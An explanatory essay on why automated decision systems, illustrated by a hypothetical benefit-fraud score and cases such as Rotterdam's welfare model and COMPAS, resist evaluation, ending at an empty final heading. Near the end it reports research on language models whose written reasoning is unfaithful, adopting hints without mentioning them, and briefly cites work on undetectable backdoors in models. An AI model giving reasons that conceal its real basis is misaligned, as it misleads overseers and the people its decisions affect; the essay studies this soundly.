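# Why automated decision systems can be impossible to evaluate, for their designers and for the people they affect

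## What automated decision systems are and who can see into them

An automated decision system is software, along with the data and staff procedures around it, that makes decisions about people or supplies scores or recommendations for those decisions. Governments use such systems to select benefit claims for investigation and to handle visa applications. Lenders use them to set credit limits, and employers have used them to sort job applicants. Some systems run without human involvement, while others only supply a score to an official who makes the decision. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) include both kinds in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. Their definition is broader than the scope of the strictest rules in EU data protection law, which apply only when a machine decides alone and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

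Automated decision systems use very different kinds of software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hand-coded systems, whose rules people write; glass-box systems, learned from data but readable; black-box systems, learned from data but not readable; general-purpose models; and agents. A fraud score can come from a spreadsheet or a neural network, and the person being scored may never find out which.

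### One claim, from data to appeal

In a hypothetical example, a city pays housing benefit on 20,000 claims. It suspects that some claimants misreport their income but cannot afford to check everyone, so it hires a software firm to build a fraud score. The firm is the system's designer, the city is its operator, and the claimants are the affected people.

For each claim, the city holds 40 fields, including household size, rent, reported income, the number of times that income changed in the past year, and missed appointments. It also has the files of 4,000 past investigations, each marked with whether the investigator found fraud. The firm uses these files to train a model, which is a formula that turns the 40 fields into one score between 0 and 100. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program adjusts them to make the scores match the recorded findings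 as closely as it can.

A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold. The city has staff for 1,000 investigations a year, and 1,000 claims score 80 or more, so it sets the threshold at 80. Nobody has argued that suspicion becomes reasonable at that score. Caseworkers don't investigate the other 19,000 claims, which makes the system's errors harder to count.

One claimant cleans offices on irregular hours and has reported a change in income three times this year. Her claim scores 83. A caseworker sees the score but not the reasons for it, asks for six months of bank statements and finds two payments she had not declared. She explains that they were loans from her sister. He does not believe her, stops the benefit and demands repayment. His decision letter cites the payments but leaves out the score. When she appeals, the tribunal examines the bank statements carefully. It never asks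 why the caseworker opened her file, because nobody has told its members about the score.

From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the help of the consultancy Accenture, to flag people among its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, according to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The model took 315 inputs, ranging from address to mental health history to hobbies, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. PS News (2023) reports that it was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its outputs, according to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

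The model is a small part of an automated decision system. Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and any of these stages could explain why the cleaner lost her benefit. When the city commissioned the system, it chose to look for claimants who receive too much. If it had asked the firm to look for people who receive too little, her three income changes might have led to a phone call offering help.

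### Two kinds of opacity

Internal opacity means that designers with full access to a system cannot establish what it does, why, or how well. External opacity means that affected people and other outsiders cannot learn these things, whatever the designers know.

Suppose the firm had sold the city a points table that gave 10 points for each change of income, 15 for a missed appointment, and so on. Any clerk could work out a score by hand, but if the city kept the table secret, the cleaner still couldn't tell how she got her score of 83. Dutch municipalities did something similar. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes the "fraudescorekaart" (fraud scorecard), a spreadsheet and a script that more than a hundred of them used to rate benefit recipients. NL Times' *Municipalities’ fraud profiling algorithm angers labor union* reports that 158 municipalities used it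 between 2004 and a court ruling in 2020, and that five continued afterwards. A union complained that the scorecard marked people as high-risk for living in a trailer or working in construction. Lighthouse Reports' journalists could reconstruct the calculations once they obtained the file, so the scores had been opaque because outsiders lacked access to the spreadsheet.

Now suppose the opposite, that the firm builds a small neural network and the city puts it on its website. The network passes the 40 fields, written as a list *x*, through 100 intermediate units and combines the results:

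$$s(x) = 100\,\sigma\big(w \cdot \max(0, Ax + b) + c\big)$$

Here *A* is a grid of 40 × 100 weights, *b* and *w* are lists of 100 numbers each, *c* is a single number, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Anybody may download these 4,201 numbers and check that the cleaner's fields give 83. Outsiders therefore see as much of the system as its designers do, but neither the cleaner nor the firm can read from the numbers a reason that would make sense in a letter.

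Secrecy does not limit what the designers themselves know, but when they cannot work something out, they cannot explain it to anyone else either. The one narrow exception is that people affected by a system may know facts about their own cases that its designers do not. The cleaner, for example, knows whether the payments were loans from her sister, which the firm does not know even with access to every weight and file.

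### What produces them

The usual starting point is Jenna Burrell's 2016 typology of opacity, which Cobbe and colleagues extend. Burrell's three forms are secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how machine learning optimises and how people reason.

Secrecy produces external opacity. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not learn how a system had calculated rental subsidies because the software was a third party's protected intellectual property. Secrecy can also affect the operator. If the firm treats its weights as a trade secret, the city that runs the system cannot inspect them.

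Technical illiteracy is also generally external. Even when the code is public, the claimant, her lawyer and the tribunal may be unable to read it, though a hired expert can. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) uses a similar threefold division (proprietary, complex and natural opacity) and sorts the three kinds by legal remedy. A court can order a company to disclose a proprietary system and can call experts to explain a complex one. Chesterman thinks neither remedy will work for naturally opaque systems, and that the law may need new forms of explanation or may have to keep machines out of some decisions.

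That last category, Burrell's mismatch between high-dimensional optimisation and human reasoning, is the one that produces internal opacity. Training adjusts all 4,201 numbers together to reduce the total error over 4,000 files. No one chooses any single weight for a reason, and a single weight has no meaning apart from the rest. A caseworker or a judge reasons with a handful of considerations, each counting for or against. In the network, the effect of a third income change depends on the other 39 fields, so the same fact can raise one claimant's score and lower another's, which makes the reason for a score hard for a person to follow.

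Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people who design, buy and run a system do not think to record things that later turn out to matter. It needs no mathematics and gets too little attention. Suppose half of the 4,000 training files came from a single neighbourhood's anti-fraud drive, nobody noted it, and three years later the staff have left. The firm can inspect every weight and the city can search all its records, but neither can find out why the model rates that neighbourhood's postcodes as such a high risk. This is internal opacity by the definition above, and it can occur even in a system as simple as a points table.

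Cobbe and colleagues propose keeping records and logs at every stage, which they expect would substantially address both unwitting and intentional opacity. That seems right for unwitting opacity if someone starts early enough, but optimistic for intentional opacity, since a city can keep immaculate records and refuse to show them. Indiscriminate disclosure can also make a system harder to understand. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the term strategic opacity for cases where an organisation deliberately presents information in an inaccessible form, and inadvertent opacity for cases where it does so without meaning to. A city that answered the cleaner's appeal with all 4,000 training files could be creating either kind.

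### How it works, why it decided, whether it works well

Complaints about a "black box" tend to run together three questions which call for different evidence.

To find out how an automated decision system works, an evaluator needs access to the system itself. In *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the European Parliament, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2019) define transparency as the availability of the system's code, design documents, parameters and, if the system learns, training data. They count disclosure to an auditor as transparency, even if the public has no access.

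Explaining why the system decided this case as it did requires the cleaner's 40 field values on the day she was scored, the version of the model then in use, the threshold, and an account of how her values led to her score. Castelluccia and Le Métayer call such an account a local explanation, while a global explanation covers the whole algorithm. A local explanation might be "with one income change instead of three, the score would have been 61". Even a perfect explanation of her score of 83 would leave out that a caseworker did not believe her about her sister, which mattered at least as much. Any record of that would be in the caseworker's notes.

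To judge whether the system works well, an evaluator needs a stated standard, such as accuracy or equal treatment of men and women, and a set of cases where somebody knows the correct answer, called the ground truth, to check the score against. Neither the weights nor the explanation can settle the question. For the fraud score, the ground truth is whether the claimant committed fraud, and the cases would have to include people who scored low.

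Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Once journalists had the Dutch scorecard, they could read it easily, but the card alone could not show whether construction workers cheat more than other people. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. Everybody understands the rule, but it may still discriminate against women on maternity leave, which shows up only when the rule is applied to real records.

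People can also know that a system works without knowing how it works. Chesterman points out that the programmers of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not explain how it came up with its strategies. Similarly, regulators routinely approve drugs based on clinical trials even when it is unclear how the drugs work.

Chesterman does not think this licence extends to legal decisions. His main example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison. The judge cited a high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to reoffend. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the tool had produced its figures. Even if COMPAS predicted extremely well, Loomis would have had no way to contest its assessment of him, and Chesterman holds that the legitimacy of a sentence depends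 on the reasoning as much as on the result.

Using a benefit-fraud score partly resembles making a medical decision and partly resembles making a legal one. Choosing 1,000 files out of 20,000 looks like triage, which a good success rate could perhaps justify. Stopping somebody's benefit is a legal decision and needs reasons. The comparison with medicine helps the city only if someone has tested the score in the equivalent of a clinical trial.

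### Levels of access

What an evaluator can find out depends on what the firm and the city hand over. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) supplies most of the standard terms for levels of access. The lowest level on its scale is the ability to query the model, which many evaluators never get. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) therefore studies more limited access, to aggregate statistics and to individual records with or without the model's outputs.

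| Level of access | What the evaluator gets | In the benefit example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Totals and rates | How many men and how many women the score flagged |
| Individual records | One row per person, with or without the model's output | 20,000 rows of fields, perhaps with the scores |
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | Made-up claims go in, scores come back |
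| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal information | The values of a few of the 100 intermediate units |
| White-box | All the model's internal numbers and computations | The 4,201 numbers |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, deployment details, internal test results | The 4,000 files, the contract, the memo on the threshold |
| Full access | All of the above, with decision records and staff | Also the caseworker's notes, and the caseworker |

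The rows are not strictly ordered, because outside-the-box access is a separate dimension that an evaluator can have with or without the weights. With black-box access, an evaluator can change one field of an invented claim and see how the score changes, but does not get data about any real claimants. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any computation on the model but cannot copy it. They propose it as a way to protect the owner's property.

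Definitions of white-box access also differ. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which argues that audits need at least black-box access, includes the source code and training procedure in white-box access but says that the training data is typically left out. Casper and colleagues don't include source code. Readers therefore have to ask whether an auditor who reports "white-box access" saw the code.

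Zaccour and colleagues use "audit" to mean an evaluation for accountability purposes. The firm's own staff, a contractor or an independent third party can carry one out. Independent third parties generally have the least leverage because, without legal standards, the audited organisation largely sets the terms of their access.

### What it takes to be accountable

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complains that people use the word "accountability" for almost anything good in government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he narrows it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or a body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum. In the invented city, they would be the council and the voters (political),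 the courts (legal), an ombudsman or audit office (administrative), peers of the people who built the model (professional), and claimants' associations (social).

Each part of the definition excludes something that might otherwise pass for accountability. A press release does not count, because nobody can question the actor about it. A voluntary briefing counts only if the actor feels obliged to give it. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still secure redress. Transparency is also not enough, so the city that puts its 4,201 weights online has not accounted to anyone until a particular forum examines the weights and questions the city, and the city may face consequences as a result.

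Cobbe and colleagues build on this definition, adding that an account has no value unless the forum can understand it and engage with it critically. The two kinds of opacity disrupt this exchange at different points. Under external opacity, the city or the firm could explain the score, but the tribunal does not know enough to ask. When the opacity is internal, the firm cannot answer the tribunal's questions because it does not know the explanation either.

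## Why reading the code or the model may not show what a system does

Suppose the tribunal in the cleaner's case does learn about the score. It orders the firm and the city to hand over all the code, the weights, the training files and the names of the staff who prepared them. It hires an expert and gives him as much time as he wants. He starts with a simple question, whether the system ever flags a claimant who has reported no income changes and missed no appointments.

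### Reading the source code

If the firm's programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand, the expert can read them. But Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) warn in *Accountable Algorithms* that reading code reveals less than advocates of transparency tend to assume. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could read, yet it passed an open review and went unnoticed for two years. The best commercial tools for finding that class of mistake also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from what the toolmakers had planned for. Heartbleed was an accident, but programmers can also hide flaws deliberately. In one annual contest, they write code that cheats at a simple job, such as counting votes, while looking innocent to other programmers.

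The expert can still learn some things by reading the code, such as which fields the program takes in and where it branches. If he can show that it treats all spotless claims identically, he can test one and infer the result for the rest. Kroll and colleagues think combining reading and testing in this way often helps.

But the code is only part of what runs. A program that relies on a shared library may behave differently once somebody updates the library. Programs often use the clock to start their random numbers, so if the city also picked some claims at random for spot checks, the expert could not reproduce the selection unless someone had recorded the time. He also cannot tell from the code whether the city was running this version on the day it scored the cleaner. Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptographic commitments to close that gap.

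An expert who tests the program without reading it cannot try every possible claim. If each of the 40 fields had only ten possible values, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible claims, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10²³ years. If he tests only a sample, the program may treat an untested claim differently from a tested one, even if the two differ in a single field.

### Rice's theorem

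No program can correctly report, for every other program, whether it ever flags a claimant with a clean record. The reason goes back to Alan Turing's halting problem of the 1930s.

Turing showed that no checker can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

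If the expert had a tool that could tell whether a program flags spotless claimants, he could take any program *Q* and write a new one that runs *Q*, discards the result, and then flags everybody. The new program would flag spotless claimants if *Q* finishes and flag nobody if *Q* runs forever. The tool's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether *Q* finishes, but Turing showed that no program can determine this for every *Q*.

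Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. This holds for any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its author wrote it, that some programs have and others lack.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but somebody may still be able to settle the question for a particular program. The points table from the earlier example only adds up a few numbers, so a clerk can prove in a minute what it gives a claimant with a clean record. Programmers can also write software in ways that make it easier to prove what it does. Kroll and colleagues describe languages that make the Heartbleed mistake impossible, and programs that come with an exact specification and a machine-checkable proof that the code satisfies it. Aerospace engineers have used such techniques to make sure that guidance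 software never crashes.

Kroll and colleagues go further and conclude that observers can never be certain that a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. Rice's theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A method that fails on some programs may still work on a particular program, even if nobody designed that program to be checked. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that tests can establish particular facts about restricted classes of programs. Their conclusion is sounder as practical advice, because large programs that weren't written to be checked are usually very hard to check.

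Proof also requires an exact statement, such as "No spotless claimant scores 80 or more." "The city investigates only on reasonable suspicion" is too vague to prove, and Kroll and colleagues point out that lawmakers often leave such phrases vague on purpose.

### Where a learned rule is

The fraud score in the example is a neural network, a fixed formula of a few thousand multiplications and additions. It always finishes, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. The expert has trouble with it for a different reason.

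When he opens the firm's code, he finds one program that trains the network and another that computes the scores. Little in either program is specific to fraud. If the firm ran the same code on a table of wines, the network would learn to tell where they came from. Kroll and colleagues write that the code shows the learning method but not the rule learned from the data. That rule is in the weights, and with other weights the same code would flag different people.

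Some learned weights are readable. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression, which has one weight per variable, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Rystrøm and colleagues cite it as a system whose logic auditors can inspect, though a regression with thousands of variables is too large for a person to hold in mind. They contrast Allegheny's model with Amazon's abandoned résumé-screening tool, which Amazon trained on ten years of résumés. The tool came to penalise applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, but no single rule in the model contained that bias for an auditor to find.

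A tiny network shows why. Let *n* be the number of income changes, and build a score from two units:

$$s(n) = 40 + 15\max(0,\,n-1) - 20\max(0,\,n-3)$$

A unit of this kind, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), is off when the value inside it is negative and on when that value is positive. With one income change, both units are off and the score is 40. Between one and three changes, only the first is on, and each further change adds 15 points. Beyond three changes, both are on, and each further change subtracts 5 points. A reader who sees the number 15 in the formula therefore can't tell how a fifth income change affects the score without knowing which units are on.

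Two units have four on-off combinations, of which three occur here. Ten units have up to 1,024, and *n* units up to 2ⁿ. The firm's network has 100 units, which gives about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. Because the units share only 40 inputs, some of these combinations cannot occur, but up to 3.6 × 10²⁸ can, each with its own straight-line formula for the score.

### Checking every possible claim

Within one combination the network is linear, so a standard solver can quickly find the highest score any spotless claimant could get. In the worst case, the expert must repeat this for every combination to answer his question with certainty.

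*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the expert should not expect a general shortcut, because verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to such a problem are quick to check, but a method that always found them quickly would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems, which no one has managed in decades of trying. If somebody hands the expert a spotless claim that scores 85, he can confirm the score in a millisecond, but it is much harder to show that no such claim exists.

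NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Katz and colleagues tried to do better on real networks. Their program, Reluplex, delays deciding whether a unit is on or off until the search requires it. They ran it on 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out failures between the tested points.

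The results were mixed. One property was that, when an intruder is distant and much slower, the network's score for the "clear of conflict" advisory stays within a fixed limit. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, in about 110 hours of computing, and timed out on four. It also timed out on the property that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. In a third case, it found an input for which a network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to replace. Nobody had designed these networks to make proofs possible, so the successes count against the strong conclusion in *Accountable Algorithms*.

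The firm's network has a third as many units and eight times as many inputs, so the spotless-record question can probably be answered. A question about equal treatment is harder. To find out whether two claimants who differ only in postcode can ever score more than five points apart, the expert has to analyse two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of units, and cover all possible claims. Katz and colleagues proved closely related properties only for small networks. Their running times are nine years old and programmers have presumably improved on them, but the problem is NP-complete whatever software is used.

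A proof also covers only the property that someone thought to check. The expert could prove fifty properties of the model without discovering that a forgotten anti-fraud drive had raised one neighbourhood's scores. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a hostile designer can plant some behaviours that are infeasible to find even with the weights and training data.

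### Dividing a score among its inputs

Because nobody can work out a model's rule by reading its weights, designers usually use a method that explains one output at a time. The most common is feature attribution, which gives each input field a share of the score.

Take a cut-down score with three yes-or-no fields: frequent income changes, a missed appointment and a high rent. A claimant with none of them scores 30, and that claimant serves as the reference, or baseline. The two behavioural fields work together:

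| What applies to the claimant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30 |
| Frequent income changes | 42 |
| Missed appointment | 36 |
| Both | 78 |

A high rent adds 5 points in every row, so a claimant with a high rent, income changes and a missed appointment scores 83. The income changes add 12 points on their own but 42 on top of a missed appointment, so their share of the 53-point difference from the baseline depends on the order in which the fields are added. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, averages each field's effect over every possible order. This gives 27 points for the income changes, 21 for the missed appointment and 5 for the rent, which sum to 53.

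Those numbers don't show how the score would change if the claimant's circumstances were different, although a claimant who received them in a letter would naturally read them as reasons. Without the income changes, the score would fall by 42 points, to 41. The rent has by far the smallest share, but with a low rent the claimant would have scored 78, under the threshold of 80, and no caseworker would have opened the file.

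The shares also depend on the baseline, even when the model and the claimant stay the same. If the firm compares the claimant with somebody who has also missed an appointment, the missed appointment's share drops from 21 points to zero and the share for income changes rises from 27 to 42.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this kind of trouble into a theorem. It covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the shares Φ add up to the difference between the score *f*(*x*) and the average score over the baseline cases μ:

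$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each field, each field's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the score goes up or down when a field rises a little, and has any rule at all for reading the answer off the attributions. Call the rule's sensitivity the probability that it answers "down" when that is true, and its specificity the probability that it answers "up" when that is true, both measured on the model where the rule does worst. Then

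$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gets one half on each and so does just as well.

With a single field, completeness forces the attribution to equal the score minus the average score. Suppose one curve rises through 83 at the claimant's value, another falls through 83 there, and both bend far away from the claimant so that each averages 30. Both get an attribution of 53, so someone who sees only the 53 can't tell which curve produced it. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the construction to many fields. Their result requires a model class flexible enough to bend away from the case in question, as ReLU networks are, and a baseline that includes cases outside the immediate neighbourhood. The theorem doesn't hold for linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere.

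Bilodeau and colleagues also found wrong attributions outside this worst case, in models that nobody had trained to fool SHAP. They show that for a family of very simple curves, with one coefficient drawn at random, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 cases, and worked out the true answers by changing each field slightly and recomputing the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, though no one could have known beforehand where they would.

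The experiments make the theorem relevant to a fraud score. SHAP does compute the values it defines, so the result does not show that explanations are worthless. The method fails when people use those values to predict what the model would do if the facts were different, which is what a claimant wants to know.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a low rent would have brought the claimant under the threshold, an evaluator can enter a low rent and look at the score. They calculate that if a model responds noticeably to small changes in any of ten fields, about 20,000 such queries will detect this more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms when it doesn't. That figure assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of fields.

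### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where, according to one method, a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely and, according to another, less likely.

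Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on several models and datasets. One model, a network with only seven input fields, was trained on records of 4,937 defendants to reproduce the high or low risk ratings of COMPAS, the tool from the Loomis case. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the fields were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so fields near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 fields. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose, 86 per cent of the responses amounted to a rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or to not knowing.

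*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods well. Many of them compute different quantities, so their results will usually differ, and a conflict between two methods is informative only when both use the same baseline and the same definition of a field's contribution. In the three-field example, for instance, two baselines gave two correct answers. But this defence does little to help the claimant, because her letter would list the shares without the baseline, which the firm would have chosen.

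More recent work on credit shows how much an explanation can depend on the choice of method. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. The two methods mostly picked the same ten fields but ranked them differently. The field that LIME ranked first, whether the borrower owns a home, came eleventh under SHAP. The system under study then passed the top four fields to a language model to write up as an explanation. Those four carried 72 per cent of the total attribution on average, so more than a quarter was left out before the language model wrote anything. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tables of data, found no method that was best across all settings.

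Even if the firm settles on one method and one baseline, the explanation can still depend on which of several suitable models it chose. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same prediction for the same person. Among defendants in the COMPAS data whom two models both rated high-risk, the main driver was prior convictions in one model and age in the other. Both explanations can be correct, because two models can reach the same prediction from different factors. But a defendant would contest a rating based on his convictions quite differently from one based on his age, and which he gets depends on the designer's choice of model.

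### Looking inside the network

Attribution methods treat the model as a formula to probe from outside, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the units inside a network compute and how they combine. Most of this research on networks' internals is on language models.

The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* held that the methods need both conceptual and practical improvement before they can deliver many of their benefits. *Unboxing the Black Box*, another 2025 review, described a field limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones. It also found no accepted measure of whether an interpretation is faithful to the network, and noted that researchers can interpret the same group of units in several different ways. For an evaluator, the lack of a measure seems more serious than the limited scale of the work, because an expert who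 tells a tribunal what part of a network does needs some way to show that another expert's conflicting interpretation is wrong.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports much the same gaps. A researcher may find that one component retrieves facts about Paris without knowing whether other components do too. Most methods for tracing a computation explain a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step, but a recommendation about a benefit claim runs to hundreds of tokens. And people who have correctly identified a mechanism cannot always use it to control the behaviour. The review calls these difficulties "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". That seems right mathematically, since neither Rice's theorem nor NP-completeness rules out understanding a particular trained network. Somebody might make progress in understanding the firm's network, which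 has only 100 hidden units, but a city that buys a large language model cannot count on similar progress.

### Written reasons from a language model

Language models can write out their reasons, which seems to avoid these problems, but the written reasons may not be a record of how the model reached its recommendation. Suppose the city replaces its score with a general-purpose model that reads the whole file, reasons in writing and recommends an investigation. The caseworker gets a fluent page about the two undeclared payments, but the model may have reached its recommendation in some other way.

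Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They can test this by adding a suggested answer to the question and checking whether the model adopts it and whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work and reports that models frequently adopt the suggested answer without mentioning it. In the city's case, the equivalent would be a model that responds to the claimant's surname but writes about her bank statements instead.

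Other tests alter a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes researchers cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning to reach it. The findings vary with the model and the task. The two papers summarise one well-known set of these experiments in opposite ways, one reporting that reasoning is less faithful in larger models and the other that it is more faithful, so a model's size is not a reliable guide to how faithful its reasoning is.

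A model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't get the right answer without it, according to work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the comparison used only one kind of hint on one multiple-choice test. It is doubtful that either finding carries over to benefit claims, because a model may not need written steps to judge that a file looks suspicious, as it would for a long calculation. It could settle on the judgement early and write the justification afterwards.

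*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions under four kinds of prompt. It compared what the models wrote with what they decided when the information they were given conflicted with what they had learned. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, showed a statistically reliable link between the two. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the relation between stated confidence and decision reversed from one kind of prompt to another. In the models that produce hidden reasoning before they answer, that reasoning tracked the decision more closely than the explanation shown to users, which is what a caseworker would normally see.

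Rystrøm and colleagues worry that such explanations persuade people even when they don't reflect how the system reached its decision. A tribunal given only a score of 83 would probably ask where it came from, but it might not ask if it were given a well-written page about bank statements that seemed to explain the score.

The expert can still treat the page as a claim to test. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models for self-consistency, describes a way to do this, which is to change the factor given as decisive and run the model again. If the page gives the two payments as the decisive reason, the expert can delete them from the file and rerun the model. If the recommendation is still to investigate, the payments were not decisive, and he would have to alter other parts of the file, one at a time or in combination, to find out what was.

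## Why test results can leave the true error rate unknown

People can test a model without understanding how it works. The city can ignore the 4,201 weights and compare the scores with what its caseworkers found. In the first year, the caseworkers investigate the 1,000 flagged claims and confirm fraud in 200. The score's precision, which is the share of flags that turn out to be right, is therefore 20 per cent.

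The council will also want to know what share of the fraud the score catches. This share is called recall, and the city cannot calculate it even though it has every existing record.

### The claims nobody checked

Let *F* be the number of frauds among the 19,000 unflagged claims. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{200}{200 + F}$$

If *F* is zero, the score caught every fraud and its recall is 100 per cent. If all 19,000 claimants are cheating, recall is 200/19,200, or about 1 per cent. The second figure is implausible, but the city's records don't rule it out, because no caseworker opened these claimants' files. The records would look the same whether 0, 190 or 1,900 of them were cheating.

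Another year of the same practice would make the estimate of 20 per cent more precise but leave recall as uncertain as before. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a general version of this. They discuss filters that pick documents for lawyers to read in a lawsuit, or studies for a scientific review, but the fraud score is the same kind of filter. If people check only the items that a filter selects, no procedure can guarantee any useful limit on what the filter missed. This is true even if the score of every unchecked item is known and the number of such items is unlimited.

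The firm's tests have the same gap. A firm would normally train the model on some of the 4,000 files and test how well it scores the rest. But each file exists because somebody once chose to investigate the claim. The test therefore measures how well the model sorts claims that past caseworkers found suspicious, and most of the 20,000 claims are not like that.

### Five hundred random checks

Caseworkers can estimate how many frauds the system missed by investigating some unflagged claims. Suppose they draw 500 of the 19,000 at random and find five frauds. That is 1 per cent, which suggests about 190 frauds among all 19,000 and a recall of 200/390, or 51 per cent.

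Five is a small number, though, and another draw of 500 might have turned up two frauds or nine. The standard exact 95 per cent interval for five out of 500 runs from 0.325 to 2.32 per cent. Multiplied by 19,000, that gives between 62 and 441 missed frauds, so

$$\frac{200}{200+441} \approx 31\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{200}{200+62} \approx 76\%$$

Just 500 investigations greatly narrowed the city's original range of 1 to 100 per cent, but the council still doesn't know whether the score catches a third of the fraud or three quarters.

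Narrowing the range further takes many checks because fraud is rare among the unflagged claims. To show that fewer than 50 frauds had slipped through, which would put recall above 80 per cent, the city would need to check about 1,100 random claims without finding any fraud. (If 50 of the 19,000 claims were fraudulent, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time.) The city has staff for 1,000 investigations a year. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that a better sampling method cannot avoid this requirement. When there are no frauds to find, any valid method needs a number of checks roughly proportional to the size of the unchecked pool divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. Their guarantees also require the city to fix the score and the threshold before it looks at the results. If it uses the 500 checks to choose a better threshold, it needs a fresh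 sample to test that threshold.

With an estimate of the missed frauds, the city can also work out the score's accuracy, the share of all claims that it gets right. The score flagged 800 honest claimants and missed about 190 frauds, which makes about 990 errors in 20,000 claims and an accuracy of 95 per cent. A model that never flagged anybody would have a higher accuracy, 98 per cent, because it would be wrong only about the roughly 390 frauds.

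Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who built or managed public-sector machine-learning projects in five countries. One, a police modeller, was predicting car accidents from 40 million records, very few of which involved a crash. The model seemed to be 100 per cent accurate, which delighted senior managers, but its precision was 20 per cent.

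### Learning from lenient judges

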